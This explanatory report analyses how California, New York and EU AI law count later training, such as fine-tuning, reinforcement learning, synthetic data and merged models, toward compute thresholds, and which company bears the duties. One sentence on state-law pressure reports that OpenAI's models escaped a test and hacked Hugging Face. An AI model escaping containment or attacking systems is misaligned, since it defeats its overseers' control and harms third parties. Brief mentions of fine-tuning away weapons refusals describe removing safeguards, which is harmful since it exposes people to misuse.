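# How AI Laws Count Fine-Tuning, Distillation and Other Later Changes Toward Training-Compute Thresholds

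## Why AI laws count computing power, and why later training complicates the count

A training-compute threshold is a number of computer operations set in an AI law. If training a model took more operations than that, the law covers the model, and some company has duties because of it. California, New York and the European Union each use such a threshold to identify the most capable general-purpose models. When one company trains a model once and never changes it, applying the threshold is simple arithmetic. But developers keep training their models after release, other companies train those models further, and still others build new models from the outputs of existing ones. All of this uses computation too, so each law needs a rule for whether it counts and which company it counts against.

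### How developers make a language model

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. Training changes these numbers. In pre-training, the first and usually by far the largest training run, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. After trillions of fragments, the model has general abilities, such as continuing a legal brief, a recipe or a computer program, but it is not yet much use as an assistant.

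Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. One form is fine-tuning, which a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier, vetoed bill defined as adjusting the weights of a trained model by exposing it to additional data. For example, a developer might fine-tune a model on sample conversations, or a hospital might fine-tune one on medical notes. Another form is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

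Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computation, which makes it harder to regulate models by counting operations.

AI laws measure training compute in FLOP, short for "floating-point operations", the kind of arithmetic that most training now uses. The state laws say "integer or floating-point operations", so a switch to whole-number arithmetic would not take a model out of the count. Training compute is the total number of operations over the whole process, whereas a processor's speed is stated in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which at its rated 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, ten thousand such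 chips would reach the three thresholds in the laws, 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, in about nine hours, a little over five weeks and about a year respectively. Real training runs take longer, since chips seldom work at their rated speed.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Heim and Koessler wrote when regulators had only begun to use compute thresholds. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to notify the government about models above 10^26 operations, and the EU had just settled on 10^25. The main argument for counting compute is still that it tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the computation used to train a model and its loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and the stakes tend to rise with capability, because a model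 that writes good software can also help a hacker and because people rely more heavily on capable models.

Counting compute also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of text fragments in the training data. Regulators can't test for dangerous abilities until there is a model to test, but they can use a compute estimate to require precautions, such as protecting the weights against theft, while training is still under way. The total is comparatively easy to check, because a company that rents out data centres can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or design. It is also hard to game, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model.

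Training with more compute also costs more, so a compute threshold keeps small firms outside the law. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, renting the chips for a 10^26 run cost about $70 million, and for a 10^25 run about $7 million. The legislator who wrote California's law gave a similar reason for his threshold. In the California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, he describes the companies at 10^26 as "spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on their most advanced models.

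Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because compute correlates only loosely with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk. They want it used only as an initial filter. The threshold identifies the models that deserve a closer look, and tests of those models then determine which precautions the developer must take. EU law already uses user numbers this way, requiring online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create.

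A compute threshold also becomes outdated over time. Better algorithms need fewer operations to produce the same ability, and cheaper chips let smaller companies reach the threshold. In April 2025 the Institute for Law & AI warned that such efficiency gains, together with distillation and the growing use of computation when a model answers a question, might leave models that merit attention below the threshold.

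### Where later training fits badly

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training, so nobody had evidence of what a combined total would predict. Fine-tuning also added little compute, usually around 1 percent of the pre-training amount. The largest share they knew of was about 14 percent, apart from a small robotics model that used about 200 percent. They also objected that many companies fine-tune the same base model repeatedly, and that measuring the total again each time would burden many of them for little gain.

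Post-training can improve a model far more than its share of the operations suggests. The same paper cites estimates that the improvement can match that from multiplying training compute by a factor of five to twenty. If a model uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training and another 1 percent in post-training, the total is 5.05 × 10^25, about half of California's threshold. Yet at the low end of those estimates, the finished model might perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10^26. A regulator who counts the post-training operations therefore misses almost as much of the improvement as one who leaves them out.

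Lawmakers in all three places nevertheless decided to count later training. That choice matters more as post-training runs grow, and the 1 percent figure described only models from 2024 and earlier. The law firm Cooley notes in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* that post-training can push a model over the threshold even if the original pre-training run stayed below it.

### The three regimes

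California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to foundation models, which are broadly trained models that people can adapt to many tasks, if their training used more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model and must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Most of the duties fall on companies that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models were then above 10^26. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the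 law's purpose as producing evidence, with companies disclosing how they handle risk and public bodies checking those disclosures.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* was originally quite different from California's law but is now a near copy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The compute threshold is again 10^26 operations, and the framework and transparency report follow California's, but the act is stricter on some points. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Those above the $500 million revenue threshold must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of its costs. These larger developers face penalties of up to $1 million for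 a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's AI Act covers many more models, because it attaches some duties to general-purpose AI models of every size and heavier ones to the most capable. The Act does not specify how much compute makes a model general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP, combined with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A narrow model above 10^23 FLOP may still not count as general-purpose, and a versatile one below it may. The Commission says that developers typically use about this much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. The provider, roughly the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, must document the model, inform the businesses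 that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the capabilities of the most advanced models and hence poses systemic risk. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it. The provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks, and must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and intrusion. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, though providers have two more years for models that were already on the market by then. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been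 able to enforce the duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and imposing fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

As of early December 2026, neither the states nor the EU had changed any of these thresholds. The EU amended the AI Act in July through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps the presumption at 10^25. It also keeps the Commission's power to change the figure by delegated act, without a new law. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend a new definition, but only the Legislature can adopt it.

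State AI laws face pressure both to become stricter and to give way to federal law. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, after its own models escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In June, two members of Congress circulated a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Illinois, by contrast, has enacted a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with those of California and New York.

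### Crossing the line and answering for it

Counting operations can establish whether a model exceeds the threshold, but the count alone can't establish which company has to write the reports, run the tests and pay the fines. When one company does all the work, there is no need to separate these two questions.

Suppose, though, that a laboratory trains a base model using slightly less computation than the threshold and publishes the weights. A software company then uses extensive reinforcement learning to make the model good at chemistry, and sells the result under its own name. If every operation since the start of training counts, the chemistry model exceeds the threshold. The laboratory never trained a model above the threshold and had no part in the chemistry training. The software company did train the model that crossed it, but most of the computation was the laboratory's. There is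 a reasonable case for holding either one responsible, and each could reasonably argue that it is not.

In California and New York, the outcome depends on how much of the computing power a company must have used itself to count as the developer. In the EU, the Commission treats the software company as a provider if its own training used more than a third of the base model's training compute.

If the base model had instead been over the threshold from the start, and the software company had spent only an afternoon giving it a friendlier tone, the modified model would still be over the threshold. But it would be odd to hold the company responsible for the model as if the company had built all of it. That would be much less odd if the company had spent the afternoon training the model to stop refusing to help with weapons, even though the number of operations might be exactly the same.

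## Which operations count toward a model's training total

Besides training the model that it eventually releases, a developer uses its computers to generate training data, score answers, run tests and try out ideas that it later abandons. Anyone who compares a model with a legal threshold has to decide which of this work to count. California and New York address the question in one sentence, while the European Commission devotes 28 numbered paragraphs to it in an annex to its guidelines.

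### The sentence in the state laws

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. The total includes the "original training run" and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act words this rule identically, except for a cross-reference.

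Post-training therefore counts, and a model's total does not restart at zero when someone builds on it. The phrase "other material modifications" also covers kinds of training that the sentence does not name. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), for example, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek describes a stage between pre-training and post-training that enabled its model to handle longer documents. This stage took 119,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one graphics processor, the usual chip for training), while post-training took only 5,000. The stage is not fine-tuning in the usual sense, but it is hard to see how it could fall outside "other material modifications".

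Neither law defines "material" or mentions synthetic data (training data written by a model), abandoned training runs, tests, helper models that score answers during reinforcement learning, or models made by blending the weights of two others. A developer could argue that the sentence is a complete list, and that generating synthetic data is not training because it changes no parameters. A regulator could reply that "shall include" introduces examples, and that a developer who has one model write trillions of words to train another is using computing power to train the second model. The regulator's reading seems closer to the purpose of the laws, but it has no obvious limit. If the computing power used to generate data counts because the training depended on that data, the computing power used in failed experiments that taught the developer how to train might count too.

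The laws also give no method for estimating the total and no margin of error. California's Department of Technology could suggest both in its recommendations on the definitions, which are due by January 1, 2027, and annually after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. New York's new office must include any recommended changes to the act in its yearly reports, which begin in 2028.

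### Two meanings of training compute in the EU

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the AI Act. But the Commission enforces the Act according to its own reading, so a developer has good reason to count compute the way their annex describes.

The European Commission uses "training compute" in two senses. For a model without systemic risk, it means the operations that contribute directly to updating the parameters. For a model with systemic risk, and for determining whether a model has systemic risk, it means cumulative training compute, which also includes other operations, such as generating private training data with a model. Developers therefore compare the narrow total with the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models and the cumulative total with the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. For example,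 if a developer uses 8 × 10^22 FLOP to update a small model's parameters and another 4 × 10^22 to generate such data, the cumulative total is 1.2 × 10^23. The developer compares only the 8 × 10^22 with the first threshold, so the model stays below it.

It is hard to tell how much of reinforcement learning counts toward the narrow total. The model first writes answers, called rollouts, and the software then uses the scored answers to update the parameters. Writing a token, the unit of text a language model handles at one time, takes about two operations per parameter. Training on a token takes about six, two to process it and four to work out how each parameter should change. If the model writes eight answers to every question and trains on all of them, the writing accounts for a quarter of the operations. If it trains only on the best of the eight, the writing accounts for almost three quarters.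 The Commission does not specify whether writing the answers contributes "directly" to the update. There is much less doubt that it counts toward the cumulative total, since the answers plainly contribute to what the model learns.

### What the cumulative total includes

The AI Act's preamble says that cumulative training compute covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission thought a complete list impossible because methods change so quickly, so it adopted a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This always includes compute used to directly update the model's parameters.

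The words "will contribute" matter because the two weeks for notifying the European Commission start when a provider knows that a model will meet the threshold, even if the model has not met it yet. A provider that has used 6 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and firmly plans to use another 5 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning already knows that the model will pass 10^25.

All the compute used to generate private synthetic data counts, including the compute for samples the developer discards. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The operations behind all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. The developer must therefore report ten times the compute that went into the samples it used.

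Some data is produced while serving customers and then used for training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the company, which makes a programming tool, uses customers' interactions with its Composer models as training signals and releases improved versions several times a day. The model wrote its answers to help paying customers, so on the preamble's wording they were not intended to enhance the model. They still contributed to its capabilities, which is the Commission's test. The annex has no rule for this overlap, and the compute involved could become large for a company with many users.

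The cumulative total also includes the compute used to produce any weights that a developer reuses. If a company takes a model that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it with another 3 × 10^24, the resulting model's total is 1.1 × 10^25. The same rule applies when a developer merges several models by averaging or otherwise combining their weights. Merging takes very little computation, but merging two unrelated models that were each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP gives the result a total of 1.2 × 10^25. The Act therefore presumes that the merged model poses systemic risk, even without any further training.

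Developers often merge models that descend from the same base, but the Commission's annex does not specify whether to count the base model's training once or once for each merged model. Suppose a base model was trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and two fine-tuned versions of it used another 1 × 10^24 each. Adding the totals of the two versions gives 1.6 × 10^25, while counting the base once gives 9 × 10^24, so the choice decides which side of the threshold the merged model is on. Only the second sum makes sense as a count of operations, because the base model was trained once. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, also count the base once when a company releases both a base model and a fine-tuned version.

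The wording of the state laws fits merged models badly. It refers to "the original training run", in the singular, but a model merged from two unrelated models has two original runs. With 6 × 10^25 operations in each run, the merged model would be a frontier model if a regulator added the runs together, but not if the regulator counted only the larger one.

### What the Commission leaves out

The Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell such data apart from everything else on the internet. That reason applies to data posted by strangers, but the exclusion applies regardless of who generated the data or when it became public. Read literally, it would allow a developer to generate a large dataset, publish it and leave the compute out of its total. Publishing valuable data helps competitors, so few developers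 would do this lightly, but one slightly above 10^25 FLOP might prefer that to the duties for systemic risk.

Evaluations and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, do not count if they are purely diagnostic. This is sensible, since counting them would penalise developers for careful testing, which uses a nontrivial amount of compute. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, notes that testing takes up a larger share of compute during post-training, partly because reasoning models write long answers.

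Operations also do not count if they improve the model only through what people learn from them. This excludes exploratory research and failed experiments in generating synthetic data, provided none of the data is used. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, all 100 count, but if it discards the whole batch as useless, none do. During post-training, the Olmo 3 team tested four learning rates, which set how far each update moves the parameters, by running four jobs in parallel for 36 hours on 256 GPUs each, or about 37,000 GPU-hours in total. If one job supplied the weights for the next stage and the other three served only to identify the best setting, three quarters of those hours would not count.

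This exclusion is very large across a whole company. Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, compared three companies' spending on the final training of released models with their spending on all computing for research and development. Final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, another Chinese company. The remainder includes some synthetic data that the Commission would count. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the shares of operations would differ from the shares of money. Even so, most of the computing these companies paid for probably falls outside all of the legal totals.

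This weakens the argument that a data centre operator can confirm a developer's total. The operator knows how many hours the chips ran, but under the annex only the developer can say which of those hours went into the final model, which into private data and which into a failed idea.

The Commission also excludes the operations used to train helper models. In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the main model's answers, and a value function predicts what score an unfinished answer will get. Training a value function as large as the main model on the same text would take about as many operations as updating the main model, and none of them would count. The Commission does not address the operations used to run a reward model, but these seem to count under the general rule because each score directly shapes an update. The total also excludes the compute that trained a teacher model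 used in distillation.

The Commission's last exclusion covers repeated calculations. Training software keeps many intermediate results in memory, and when memory is short, it deletes some and computes them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass adds about a third to the operations without improving the model. Excluding these repeats ensures that two developers who train identical models on different hardware report the same total.

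The table compares these rules with the state laws. Where the state laws don't address a point, a court or regulator would have to choose between the two readings above.

| Work | EU, narrow total | EU, cumulative total | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Updates in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Count |
| Answers written during reinforcement learning | Unclear | Count | Probably count |
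| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Probably does not count | Counts | Silent |
| Public synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count | Silent |
| Merged weights | Unclear | Count | Silent |
| Evaluations and failed experiments | Do not count | Do not count | Silent |
| Training of reward models | Does not count | Does not count | Silent |

### Two ways to estimate the total

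Developers rarely count operations one by one. The Commission accepts any method of estimation that is accurate enough, and describes two.

The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H one chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that speed the chips achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 GPU-hours to train on Nvidia H100 chips. Multiplying that by 3,600 seconds per hour, 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50 percent utilisation gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

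The architecture-based method starts from the model. In general, a developer multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. For large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters for every token, this gives the common approximation:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Training compute is approximately 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. D counts a token each time it is used in training. For example, one model in the annex was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which the Commission treats as about 10 trillion tokens.

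Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models, which, unlike dense models, use only a few of their many groups of parameters for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The formula yields 6 × 10^25 FLOP with all the parameters, well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^24 with only the active ones, well below it. The hardware method shows that the formula must use the active parameters. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, whose top speed in 16-bit arithmetic Denain and Wu put at 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. Even running without pause in 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast, the chips could have performed only 1.9 × 10^25 operations, too few for the higher estimate. The Commission defines P as the total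 number of parameters, which is correct only because it limits the formula to dense models. A reader who overlooks that limit could overestimate a model's training compute by a factor of 18.

Chips run faster when they handle numbers less precisely. The Commission wants all operations counted equally, regardless of precision, so a developer who switches to 8-bit training has to use the chip's higher 8-bit speed for H. The state laws refer to operations without mentioning precision, so the natural reading is that they also count all operations equally.

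Utilisation is harder to determine, especially in reinforcement learning, where chips spend much of their time generating answers one token at a time. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. Ten million H100-hours of reinforcement learning amount to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP at 5 percent utilisation and 7.1 × 10^24 at 20 percent. A developer can measure its own utilisation, but a regulator who knows only the number of hours can't estimate the total accurately.

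The Commission allows an error of 30 percent of the reported estimate, partly because some estimates are made before training ends, and asks providers to document their assumptions and the uncertainty. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP complies if the true figure is between 6.3 × 10^24 and 11.7 × 10^24, a range that extends above the 10^25 threshold. In general, the true figure may be above the threshold when the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, and below it when the estimate is between 10^25 and about 1.4 × 10^25. The Commission does not say what a provider should do when the range includes the threshold. A cautious provider would notify the Commission and could then argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

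### A worked case

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Reinforcement learning adds 2 × 10^25, and generating private synthetic data adds 1.5 × 10^25, for a total of 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP.

The model exceeds the EU's systemic-risk threshold whichever later steps count, because pre-training alone is seven times that threshold. In California and New York, the result depends on whether the compute for synthetic data counts, which the relevant sentence in the two statutes does not settle. If it counts, the total is above 10^26 operations and the model is a frontier model; otherwise, the total is 9.2 × 10^25 and neither law applies to the model.

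Whether discarded samples count matters just as much. If the 400-billion-parameter model generated the data itself, at two operations per parameter per token, then 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP produced about 19 trillion tokens. If the developer kept one token in ten, a state regulator who counted only the compute used to generate the kept tokens would add 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.5 × 10^25, for a total of 9.35 × 10^25, again below the threshold. The total reaches 10^26 only if the regulator adopts the Commission's rules on both discarded samples and synthetic data.

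In Europe, the choice of which operations to count can decide whether a model a tenth of the size crosses the threshold. If the model has 40 billion parameters, trains on the same 30 trillion tokens, and uses a tenth as much compute for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, its cumulative total is 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the 10^25 threshold, so the AI Act presumes systemic risk. If the synthetic data were public, the total would be 9.2 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Both totals are within the 30 percent error margin of the threshold.

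### How large post-training has become

In the worked case, reinforcement learning makes up about a fifth of the total, which would have been an odd assumption two years earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts post-training compute, until recently, at usually about 1 percent of pre-training compute, the same figure that Heim and Koessler gave for fine-tuning. For DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, post-training took only 0.2 percent of GPU-hours. That figure excludes work on DeepSeek's separate R1 series, from which the company transferred some of V3's reasoning ability.

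From about September 2024, new methods for training models to reason during post-training let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold and still get the same performance, Epoch AI estimates. In its example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million and leave post-training unchanged. Post-training's share of the total spending would rise from 1 percent to 9 percent. Epoch AI thinks this is why OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which it outperformed on many tasks. Because a better model can have a lower compute total, the total is a less reliable way for a law to identify the most capable models.

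Developers then increased post-training. For V3.2, released about a year after V3, DeepSeek's post-training budget was more than 10 percent of the pre-training cost. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reported that xAI used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

Grok 4 also shows how uncertain outside estimates are. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest total Epoch AI knew of as of mid-2026, and 246 million H100-hours. Epoch AI warns that both figures rest largely on vague public statements by xAI. By the hardware formula, the figures agree only if the chips averaged about 57 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, which is high for a run with so much reinforcement learning. xAI's launch slides seemed to suggest that half the hours went to reinforcement learning. If so, and if utilisation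 was 35 percent in pre-training and 10 percent in reinforcement learning, the total would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, with reinforcement learning supplying only 22 percent of it. Both totals are above 10^26, but with the same uncertainty about a model nearer that threshold, an outside observer could not tell whether the law applied.

The largest published shares of compute from later training come from Cursor, which built its Composer models on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Digital Applied (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said in March 2026 that about a quarter of the compute in Composer 2 came from the base model. For Composer 2.5, released in May, Cursor attributes 85 percent to its own additional training and reinforcement learning. It also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In some of them, a program deleted a feature from working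 software and the model had to rebuild it. Cursor has not disclosed whether the 85 percent is a share of operations, GPU-hours or money, or whether it includes the compute used to create these tasks.

If the base model's 15 percent is a share of operations, Composer 2.5 exceeds 10^25 FLOP as long as Kimi K2.5 took more than 1.5 × 10^24. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, so by the usual formula it would have passed that figure after about 8 trillion tokens, roughly half of what DeepSeek used for V3. Composer 2.5 is therefore probably above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. For Composer 2.5 to exceed 10^26, Kimi K2.5 would have needed about 78 trillion tokens, more than twice the largest dataset among the Commission's examples, so Composer 2.5 is probably below the threshold in California and New York.

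## California and New York: whose computing power makes a company a frontier developer

Moonshot trained the base model for Composer 2.5, and Cursor did the rest of the training. If a later Composer model took more than 10^26 operations to train in total, it would be a frontier model in California and New York, even if neither company had supplied that many alone. But the duties in both laws fall on a "frontier developer", and lawyers can read the definition of that term in two ways. Cursor would either count only its own training or also count the operations Moonshot used to produce the weights Cursor started from.

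### The two definitions

California's law defines the model and the company separately, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The computing power counted for a frontier model includes what is used for modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to meet the "technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model.

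New York's Senate Bill 8828, which amended the RAISE Act, copies both definitions almost word for word. If a court or agency in one state interprets them, lawyers in the other will therefore have a strong argument for the same interpretation.

Both laws count computing power separately for each model. A company that spends 4 × 10^25 operations on each of five models has used 2 × 10^26 in all, but it is not a frontier developer, because no single model exceeds the threshold.

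The reference to "technical specifications" causes the difficulty. These are the number 10^26 and the rule for adding up operations, and that rule counts the original training run. Neither law specifies whether the "preceding foundation model" must be the developer's own, or who "the developer" is when one company trains a model and another modifies it.

### Counting only a company's own operations

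On the own-compute reading, a company counts only the operations it has carried out or plans to carry out on the model. The words "the person has used" favour this reading, because a company that downloads a base model uses the weights, but another company used the computing power that produced them.

The own-compute reading also keeps the compute condition from being redundant. Every frontier model took more than 10^26 operations, by definition. If a modifier could count the base model's operations as its own, anyone who trained a frontier model would automatically meet the condition, and it would exclude nobody. Courts usually avoid interpretations that leave part of a statute without effect. A defender of the other reading could reply that the condition covers unfinished training. A developer one week into a huge run doesn't yet have a model that took 10^26 operations, but the words "intends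 to use" bring that developer under the law anyway. However, this reply doesn't explain why the condition also includes the words "has used".

Other parts of California's law also favour the own-compute reading. In its findings, the Legislature aims to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The Department of Technology, which reviews the definitions each year, must consider how to make "frontier developer" apply to developers of frontier models "who are themselves at the frontier" of AI development. That phrase implies that some developers of frontier models are not at the frontier, and the obvious example is a company that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's model.

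The legislative history also hints that a company that needed only a few chips and a downloaded model would not be a frontier developer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing shortly before the bill became law, describes a frontier developer as someone who has trained or plans to train a frontier model and "has access to the level of compute required". That would be a strange description of such a company, although it is a loose paraphrase, since a company can have access to a large data centre and use very little of it.

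On this reading, the rule about later modifications still stops a developer from treating its own pre-training and reinforcement learning as separate projects, each below the threshold.

### Taking over the base model's total

On the inherited-compute reading, a modifier starts from the base model's total and adds its own operations. The argument relies on the cross-reference to the specifications. A frontier developer must have used as much computing power as would meet them, and a total calculated according to them includes the original run. The text does not require the modifier to have done that run itself, although the drafters could have added that requirement in two or three words.

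California's act also directs courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes". One of those purposes is to give the public and the government timely information about the most advanced models. An interpretation under which no company has to supply that information for some of those models serves this purpose badly.

Still, the cross-reference is most naturally read as supplying an amount of computing power, which the rest of the sentence requires the person to have used. The Legislature also knew that the law had gaps. It acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The own-compute reading therefore fits the text better, but not so clearly that a company with much at stake could safely rely on it.

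### Three cases

The readings give different answers in two of the three cases below and the same answer in the third.

| Case | Model's total | Frontier developer on the own-compute reading | Frontier developer on the inherited-compute reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company adds 10^24 operations to a laboratory's 2 × 10^26 model | 2.01 × 10^26 | The laboratory | The laboratory and the company |
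| A company adds 6 × 10^25 to a laboratory's 6 × 10^25 model | 1.2 × 10^26 | Nobody | The company |
| One company does both halves of 6 × 10^25 itself | 1.2 × 10^26 | That company | That company |

When a company fine-tunes a laboratory's 2 × 10^26-operation model using 10^24 operations, it increases the total by half a percent. On the own-compute reading, it has used about 1 percent of what it would need to become a frontier developer. The laboratory must publish a transparency report on the model it released, but nobody has to publish one on the modified version, even if the fine-tuning removed the model's safeguards. The laboratory must also report critical safety incidents involving "its frontier models", but neither law specifies whether this includes versions that someone else has altered. New York's act preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else is responsible for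 any harm.

If two companies contribute 6 × 10^25 operations each, the own-compute reading results in a frontier model with no frontier developer. No company then has to publish a transparency report, adopt a framework for managing catastrophic risk or report incidents. The inherited-compute reading makes the second company responsible for all of the training, including the half that the first company did. The first company is not a frontier developer on either reading, because its own model never reached the threshold.

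Let b be the operations in the base model and m the operations that the modifier adds. The result is a frontier model if b + m is greater than 10^26. The inherited-compute reading makes the modifier a frontier developer whenever that is true, but the own-compute reading does so only if m alone is greater than 10^26. If neither b nor m exceeds 10^26 but their sum does, the model has no frontier developer under the own-compute reading. With two companies, such a model could total up to 2 × 10^26 operations.

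A company that does both halves itself is a frontier developer on either reading, and only the date it became one is uncertain. If it intended from the start to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations on the model, the law covered it as soon as training began. If it planned only the first half and decided on the second a year later, the law covered it no earlier than the date of that decision.

A corporate group might try to avoid this result by having one subsidiary do the pre-training and another the reinforcement learning. Both laws add affiliates' revenue together for the $500 million test, but neither mentions affiliates in the compute test. If the compute test counts only the computing a company does itself, each subsidiary could argue that it had used only 6 × 10^25 operations. That argument would be harder in New York, where "person" includes a group acting in concert.

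The choice of reading matters much less for companies that do most of a model's training than for those that do little of it. Cursor says its own training supplied 85 percent of the compute for Composer 2.5. If it supplied the same share for a later model, its own training would pass 10^26 operations once the total passed about 1.18 × 10^26, so the readings would disagree only for totals between 10^26 and about 1.18 × 10^26. For a company that supplied half a percent of the operations, they would disagree until the total reached 2 × 10^28.

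### How many companies the wider reading would cover

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a frontier model with 400 billion parameters on a million tokens of medical notes. This takes 2.4 × 10^18 operations by the usual formula, about as many as one A100 chip performs in two hours at its rated speed. The hospital would become a frontier developer under the inherited-compute reading. It could object that its changes were not "material", because the phrase "other material modifications" suggests that fine-tuning must be material too. But the word is not defined, so the hospital could not be sure that this argument would succeed.

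Few models are available for this kind of fine-tuning today. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's client alert, reports a handful of models above 10^26 but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Any of these models released with open weights could have many fine-tuners.

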